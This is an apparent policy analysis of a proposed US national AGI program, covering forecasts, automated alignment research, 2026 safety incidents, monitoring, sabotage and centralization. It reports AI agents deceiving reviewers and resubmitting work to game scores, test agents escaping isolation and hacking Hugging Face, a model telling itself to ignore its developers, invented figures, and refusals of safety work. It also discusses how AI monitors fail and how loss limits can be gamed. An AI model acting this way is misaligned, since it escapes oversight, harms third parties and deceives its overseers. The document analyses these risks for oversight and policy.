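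### What theory predicts about larger models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51.

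Theory predicts loss better than any other part of AI. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase computing power, data and model size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

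But loss does not measure what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages.

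Simple trend lines for loss can fail too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a year of progress at the old rate now takes around seven weeks. The acceleration could be partly an artifact, since OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code and has changed how its models divide text into tokens.

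Fermi could predict almost exactly when his reactor would sustain a chain reaction, but nobody knows how low a model's loss would have to be for it to become an AGI, or whether any loss would be low enough without further advances in the later stages of training.

### Whether money can buy the missing ideas

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argued in 2024 that funding cannot force AGI into existence. Critics of the War on Cancer had made a similar objection. Private companies have since tested part of the claim by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and their models later solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

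Thórisson gets some support from Kaplan, who writes that better algorithms have contributed more to this progress in recent years than larger amounts of computing. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every other model at the time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The government training run that Berg and Ho imagined would use at least 2,000 times as many. A state would find it much easier to get more chips than to get a better algorithm.

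However, Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out their ideas. Money seems to have helped produce the new science by paying for experiments and the people who ran them. The companies have not built anything that everyone accepts as AGI, so Thórisson may still be right about the final step. But the argument is a weaker reason to reject a program than it was in 2024. A better reason is that companies already pay for this research, so a sponsor would have to show what public money would add.

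### How much faster AI makes AI research

AI might also find the remaining ideas itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish the share of their AI research that AI performs, and releases a first set of its own figures. It plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, or about 1.2 to 2.4 times across METR's range.

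A speed-up of 1.7 is possible even if AI does less than half of the research. A laboratory would reach it if AI instantly completed 41% of the work and people took as long as before over the other 59%. The time people needed for their share would then limit the speed-up, however fast the AI became.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and disclosed where they depended on the removed evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A government considering a program should ask to see the full version.

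### What forecasters expect

METR's estimate led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

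The table also includes forecasts from a debate between the group's Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes the debate.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
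| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

The 2027 and 2040 dates refer to different milestones, so comparing them directly exaggerates the disagreement. On the one question that Kokotajlo and Erdil both answered, one gave 20% and the other more than 50%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more alarmed than most of the forecasters in the table. He thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026).

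These forecasts change quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's dates barely changed in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but in November one assessment of one company moved them sharply. OpenAI's loss figures, a different kind of measurement from a different company, also suggest faster progress.

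A sponsor can judge a program without deciding whose forecast is right. Suppose Congress approved a program that took three years to spend its money and produced results in 2030. If Kokotajlo is right, companies will probably have built AGI before then. If Erdil's forecast of 2040 is closer, important discoveries will probably still be missing at the program's deadline. The program would speed up AGI most if the main remaining problem is a shortage of computing power that companies cannot solve by themselves in time.

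### Alignment failures that researchers can measure

The best small-scale evidence on alignment comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their findings and used them to plan the next attempt.

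A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one. If a model is truthful 60% of the time and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. The evaluator combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method could not score well by improving only some of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and none on another gives a geometric mean of zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 45%.

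For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up under a separate audit, in which an AI tried to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The test favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a laboratory can afford many attempts.

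In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the reviewer and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have missed the same things the agents did.

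### What the alignment tests leave out

Every failure in that study already had several good tests. When the agents worked from only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains survive the long period of further training on other tasks that a company would normally do.

No theory predicts how alignment methods will behave in much stronger systems. Larger models offer some reassurance, but a 4.7-fold increase is modest. The National Ignition Facility was 45 times as powerful as the laser before it, and its most serious problems appeared only at full scale. An AI system could likewise fail in ways that weaker models never did, or fail only after days of independent work.

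OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's Jared Kaplan likewise cites "uncertainties about alignment" as a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight. Both companies sell AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate these problems.

Alignment researchers also have to decide which projects are worth pursuing, and models are poor at this. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write safety research proposals, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were confident.

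Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. This bias might be fixable. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so better general ability does not automatically bring better judgment of research.

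### Whether AI will supply the missing alignment science

Supporters of a fast program can accept all this and argue that AI will do the missing alignment research along the way. Today's models would help align slightly stronger ones, and each generation would then help align the next. The automated researchers' results make the early steps look plausible. The hydrogen bomb is a precedent of sorts, since physicists found a workable design only after the government had ordered the work.

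But unlike a bad bomb design, which fails obviously, a bad alignment method may appear to work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this objection for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not secretly pursuing their own aims, but worry that much alignment research requires judgments people make badly, such as whether good behavior in a test will continue in real use. If developers train AI on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a developer that wrongly believes a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistakes.

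Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence that shares the same weaknesses. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of pursuing a hidden aim. Five tests each miss such a model 20% of the time, and a safe model always passes. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all five 0.032% of the time, so a model that passes them all has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of being dangerous.

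Suppose there is also a 5% chance that all five tests share a flaw that makes them miss any hidden aim. The chance that a passing model is dangerous then rises to about 1 in 80. More tests of the same kind hardly reduce that risk, even if AI can produce hundreds of them. The extra safety margins before the Castle Bravo test had the same weakness.

Defenders of automation can reply that human researchers share assumptions too, and that current models seem willing to assist honestly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances. Two of the models often refused to do the work, which would be a practical problem for a program that depended on them. The study also used older models, and finding no sabotage does not answer an objection about honest mistakes.

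A sponsor can test the argument before relying on it. An outside team could train models with hidden aims, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the automated researchers identify. A planted aim may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, so failing this test would be more informative than passing it. Until automated researchers pass such tests, a program should treat their help as a reason to fund alignment research, but not to commit to a date for AGI.

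### What would count as AGI

The common definitions of AGI give different answers about the same system.

| Standard | Have current systems met it? |
|---|---|
| At least as good as people in every cognitive domain (the US-China commission's 2024 wording) | No, judging by the Epoch AI work trial |
| Better than "the sharpest human minds at every task" (the same definition) | No |
| Better than people at "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's 2018 charter) | Probably not, though it depends on how one counts work |
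| A company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI (AI Futures Project) | Not publicly |
| Human-level efficiency at unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | Yes, on average, for GPT-6 Astra |

A program could reach the AI Futures Project's standard while its system was still bad at teaching children or running a shop. A program could also meet OpenAI's standard without contributing much to science. A sponsor that wants faster research should therefore set different goals from one that wants economic growth.

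The 2026 order telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" makes this harder. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so it should not affect what existing laws cover. But an agency that bought an ordinary chatbot could now truthfully announce that it had deployed Super Intelligence, and its reported spending on Super Intelligence could rise from zero to its entire AI budget without any new work. A change log should catch this kind of relabeling, but the order applies before a program has written its goal.

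Technical measures are more precise, but they can be gamed. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could cheat by making a capable model's loss look high. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z might be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite. If a program's goal were low loss, its managers would instead be tempted to train on text resembling the test.

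Fixed tests also stop being useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A better goal might be to pass a test of several hundred real tasks from many occupations, with the passing score set by having qualified people do the same work. A separate group would have to keep the tasks secret and replace any that leaked. The program would also need a separate alignment goal with its own budget. Otherwise, its managers could declare success with a system that does the work but cannot be trusted.

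### How much depends on language models

Most leading AI companies build large language models through pretraining and reinforcement learning. If this method could not produce the learning ability that Patel finds missing, many of these competing companies' projects would fail for the same reason. Nearly all the evidence behind the forecasts that AGI will arrive soon also comes from language models.

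Language models have been more adaptable than this suggests. When OpenAI's pretraining loss stopped improving much after GPT-4, its researchers made progress through reinforcement learning, and in 2026 pretraining began to improve again. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Language models are therefore a broader bet than Japan's logic-programming computers were, though they are still a single approach.

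Alignment research may be narrowing faster. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used one basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. The agents mostly followed whatever dominated the published literature. When required to propose more unusual methods, they scored at least as well on the tests they were working on. In the separate audits, the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A program that relied on automated researchers could use such a rule to keep exploring a range of methods with little loss in performance.

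A state program could widen or narrow the range of technical approaches being explored, depending mainly on how it used its computing. Pooling companies' chips for one huge training run, as in Berg and Ho's largest estimate, would leave fewer for testing other ideas. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most recent progress, the loss of those tests could outweigh the gain from a larger run. The US-China commission's plan for long contracts with AI and data center companies would also mostly support the existing approach. Chessen and Martell's civilian program would do more to widen the range, since it would fund approaches that companies neglect.

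Alternative approaches can be worth funding even if they will probably fail. Suppose language models have a 70% chance of reaching a program's goal and an unrelated approach has a 3% chance. Adding the alternative raises the program's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, because it matters only in the 30% of cases where language models fail. If success is worth $1 trillion, the alternative is worth about $9 billion, which would pay for many small research teams.

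This calculation counts every success as equally valuable, but an AGI that nobody can align may do more harm than good. An approach that makes a system's reasoning easier to inspect could therefore be worth funding even if it is slower than language models. Companies racing one another have little reason to pay for it, so it is one of the clearer uses for public funds.

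## Safety, rivals and the choice between one AGI project and several

A government that took over AGI development would inherit safety problems that private developers had not solved by late 2026. It would also give rival governments a new reason to act. How serious these dangers became would depend partly on whether the government ran one project or let several continue.

### How companies handled speed and safety in 2026

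In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

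California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

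OpenAI has itself disclosed six smaller incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). One unreleased model wrote notes to itself during long tasks that included instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Another looked for leaked passwords on a public code site, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that models reached real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

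Many security experts told reporters that basic precautions would have prevented much of this. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak security and models that improved faster than the company expected. A state could fix weak security with money and discipline. It would find it harder to predict how fast models will improve, so engineers would still be designing controls for an agent before they had measured its abilities.

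OpenAI slowed down several times. The table relies mainly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and on EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) describes the October change, and Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) describes the canceled release.

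| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| By August 18 | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 23 | Announced an end to internet access during frontier training |
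| November 18 | Published rules requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to release |

The company also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every run where models used tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. Under the August rules, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes and pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. That allows about an hour, compared with the roughly 60 hours that the Hugging Face attack reportedly lasted. Since then, OpenAI has added an automatic pause for any research model that reaches the internet, and a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

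The September pause is modest evidence of improvement because OpenAI's own monitors caught the model this time, but the model had still found a way out. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. Such monitors may share the blind spots of the models they watch.

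OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A company can therefore withhold a finished product even in a competitive market, although this delay was short because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't prevent accidents during research, such as the attack on Hugging Face by experimental agents.

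Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. It argued in a 186-page risk report that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither company has stopped developing stronger models. Both are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a financial reason to keep going and a reason to avoid a scandal.

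### Which checks would survive in a secret program

A state program would keep some of these checks and lose others, especially if it were secret.

| Check on companies in 2026 | In a secret state program | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and monitoring | Would survive if managers kept paying for them | Physically separate networks and a protected budget |
| Safety reviews between stages | Would survive, but reviewers might answer to the program's director | An outside body with a veto |
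| Victims who report an attack | Weaker, because victims would not know whom to call | A cyber agency that must trace and report attacks |
| Public disclosure | Mostly lost | Prompt reports to Congress, and public warnings of hazards |
| Regulators and lawsuits | Mostly lost | An inspector with legal access to staff and records |
| Customers and investors | Lost | No close equivalent |

Monitoring would be the easiest thing to cut under deadline pressure. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a manager who switched it off could run up to 20% more work on the same chips. A sponsor should put the monitors' chips in a separate budget.

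Private safety reviews are not very independent either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decision. A government could give the decision to a separate agency, just as the decision to authorize a vaccine belonged to the FDA rather than Operation Warp Speed.

A state could also require better evidence of safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admits that nobody can yet write an equally rigorous one for AI. A government could still require the documents and pay outside scientists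 with security clearances to look for flaws in them.

The legal checks would be harder to replace. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. California generally could not regulate a federal agency, and the European law exempts AI used only for defense or national security. OpenAI also says any of its staff can flag an incident for disclosure, but someone on a government project who disclosed a classified accident could go to prison.

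### The threat of sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a national bid for superintelligence would invite attack. A government that expects a rival to gain lasting military dominance has little reason to wait. It could start by spying, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, and finally bomb data centers or their power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat could keep the peace by discouraging every country from making such a bid.

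Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a standoff in which governments threaten to disrupt each other's AGI projects would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Governments would have to be able to see and disrupt each other's progress, so each project's security would need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state. Large data centers make projects fairly easy to see and attack today, but that could change if progress required fewer chips.

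Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a rival project has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and that spies would detect this 80% of the time when it was true but also report it 10% of the time when it was false. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be starting a conflict over a false one. Officials have confidently misread a rival before, as they did with the missile gap.

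Past attacks on nuclear programs suggest that covert sabotage is more likely than bombing, at least between major powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but no state is known to have openly attacked the weapons program of a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage tends to delay a program rather than end it. The 1943 raid on Norway's heavy water plant, for example, stopped production for only a few months.

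A sponsor should nevertheless allow for delays from sabotage in its schedule. In the earlier head-start example, a crash program let a government succeed 12 months sooner. A 50% chance of an attack that caused a two-year delay would cancel that gain on average.

### China's response and the case for talks

So far China's best documented response to American progress has been imitation. Some Chinese developers use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

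Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In a Reuters story published in November, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a state project that kept its best models to itself would slow China down. But it would also keep those models from American businesses and scientists, and give China a stronger reason to steal them. Before approving a closed project, a sponsor should ask for an estimate of how many months behind Chinese developers would be without distillation.

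Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters. The two governments are at least discussing AI, but they would find it much harder to agree on a limit on training.

An archived RAND newsletter describes a study of whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The answer depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country that races also causes an expected loss of *x* to both, from accidents or war.

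| Loss caused by each racing country (*x*) | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Race | Race | Both race and get 1 each, instead of 3 |
| 1.5 | Hold back | Race | Depends on whether they trust each other |
| 2.5 | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back and get 3 each |

In the middle row, inspections could stop a race that neither country wants. In the top row, inspections would not be enough, because each government would still gain by racing even if it knew its rival was holding back. The numbers are invented. The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and the less worried one may then race anyway.

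Beliefs about what the winner would gain matter just as much. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants considered how the United States should respond to a contest with China over AGI. They took options that could make a crisis more dangerous more or less seriously depending on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether that country's advantage would last. A sponsor should commission such an assessment before a crisis, from people who would not run the program.

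### One project or several

The most careful comparison of the two arrangements is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes as a rough research note. Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, but its best guess is that centralizing would probably do harm, mainly by concentrating power.

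A single project would end the race between American companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Regulation could also restrain companies without merging them. Competition sometimes helps safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can be cautious while competing, but its closest rival did not share the burden.

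A single AGI project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen it and allow more time to be careful. But China might speed up in response, and a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause at the most dangerous moment, however large its lead.

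**Theft.** A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of losing their best model to spies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 49%. A single project would be safer even if spies tried harder to steal its model and its risk was 40%. But if the government helped the three companies cut their risk to 10% each, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27%, which is lower than the single project's 40%.

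Government help may be essential to security whether there is one AGI project or several. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without such help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. But state control does not guarantee security, since Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project.

**Concentration of power.** A single project would have no competitor with similar technology and would work closely with the president. Its leaders could keep the best systems for themselves, since they would not need to sell them to stay in business. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, hidden training that makes an AI serve a particular person or group. With only one project, fewer independent experts could find them. Outsiders have already helped in a less extreme case, if California is right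 that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

Most AI companies build language models in similar ways, so merging them into one project would remove less technical variety than one might expect from their number. They still make different choices about training and safety, and a single director could end many of those experiments. A state could preserve some variety by funding separate teams, as the Manhattan Project did, but they would stay independent only as long as the director allowed it.

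The case for centralizing is strongest if only one project could be made secure, regulation could not stop companies from racing, China would lack the chips to respond, and the danger of losing control of AI outweighs the danger that people would abuse it. Forethought acknowledges that its best guess could be wrong in any of these ways. It says its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, lower than many people's, and a reader who thinks the chance is 50% could reasonably favor centralizing.

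Barnett and Scher add that a government could slow or halt AI more easily with fewer developers to coordinate. This may be the best argument for a merger, because OpenAI's pauses did not stop other developers. But a government could also get that power without a merger. Forethought suggests that several projects could continue under a central body, whose approval they would need to train any significantly more capable AI. Another possibility is a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them.

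Aschenbrenner predicts a merger. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that officials will step in once the evidence for AGI becomes overwhelming, as they did with the atomic bomb. Forethought replies that governments can use contracts and partnerships without creating a single project. Rising costs need not force a merger either. If AGI earned $500 billion and each project cost $200 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit.

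Given this much uncertainty, central approval of large training runs looks like a better starting point than merging the companies. A government could still merge them later, but it would struggle to recreate independent companies after combining their staff, chips and secrets.

### How a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways an American national project could fail, roughly in the order they might occur. The last column shows what a sponsor could ask for beforehand.

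| Failure | Example | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a lead | China overtakes the United States | An independent estimate of the lead |
| Spread of dangerous abilities | Terrorists use AI to make biological weapons | A security test by outside attackers |
| War | A rival attacks, or threatens to | A forecast of rival responses |
| Technical limits | The project runs out of chips, or its methods stop improving | Evidence from smaller systems |
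| Misalignment | People lose control of the AI | Alignment tests with agreed passing scores |
| No decisive advantage | The AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence | A reason for needing such an advantage |
| Failure of government | Leaders seize power, or are too afraid of abuse to use the AI | Legal limits on who can command it |

If a project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures and the risks were independent, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. At 95% each, the chance would be 70%. These figures are only a rough guide because real risks are related. For example, a rushed project is more likely both to misalign its AI and to frighten rivals.

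The list applies to a project that seeks control over AI development worldwide. A program with a more modest aim, such as safe AI for scientific research, would not need a decisive advantage over other countries and would give them less reason to attack. Barnett and Scher's preference for a halt may also make them pessimistic about the alternatives. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under a national project and equally high if companies continue with little regulation. They think a national project would reduce misuse but raise the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule.

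### Safeguards and keeping options open

Several proposed safeguards would make a centralized project less dangerous. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, publishing its risk analyses, and restricting its right to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of whistleblower channels, outside verification, and commitments to have specific protections in place once a model reaches a given level of ability. They also want advance plans for relieving military or commercial pressure to move quickly.

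A government could repeal all of these rules. Forethought says it has seen no convincing account of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Safeguards that other institutions control are harder to remove. For example, Congress could require separate approval for each large purchase of chips, and a court could have the authority to release the inspector's reports.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that does not depend on winning the race. It recommends making the country's AI systems harder to disrupt and developing defenses against AI-enabled weapons. The idea draws on the Cold War, when missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack gave both sides less reason to strike first. Similarly, a country that could cope with a rival's AGI would be under less pressure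 to rush its own. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also calls for putting resilience and risk management at the center of national AI strategy.

Frelinger and Mueller's approach would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2040, and no matter who built it first. It would be much less useful if the first country to reach AGI could quickly defeat every defense. Supporters of a race assume something close to this but have not shown it. Nuclear weapons did not give the United States that kind of power, even during the four years when no other country had them.

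### Reviewing the commission's proposal

The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation for an AGI program is short enough to review line by line.

| Question | What the recommendation offers | What to add before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Is the science ready? | No assessment | Separate reviews of capability and alignment |
| What is the goal? | Two conflicting standards for AGI | One standard, a secret test with a passing score, and a change log |
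| How many approaches? | Long contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | Money reserved for approaches unrelated to language models |
| Who controls safety? | No safety authority | An outside agency with a veto, and a separate budget for monitoring |
| How will rivals respond? | An assumption that a race exists | Independent evidence of a Chinese program, and a forecast of China's response |
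| One project or several? | No decision | Central approval of large training runs, with no merger for now |
| When should it stop? | No budget, deadline or stopping rule | A limit on each stage's cost, and results that would end it |

A sponsor should not approve the program as written, but it could approve a first stage to gather the missing evidence. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program would spend $244 billion a year, and 1% of that, about $2.4 billion, would fund a substantial program of alignment research, security testing and work on neglected approaches. The first stage would not include a large data center or use the DX priority rating, because using the rating could divert chips from companies that are already ahead, including chips they need for monitoring.

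The sponsor would then set conditions for spending more. One could be to repeat the earlier trial with planted hidden aims on the program's own alignment tests. If the tests caught all of 60 planted models, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. To show a rate below 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300. The tests would also have to clear most of the ordinary models, since a test that flags everything is useless. A separate team would try to help an agent escape, and an escape that the program's monitors missed would block the next stage.

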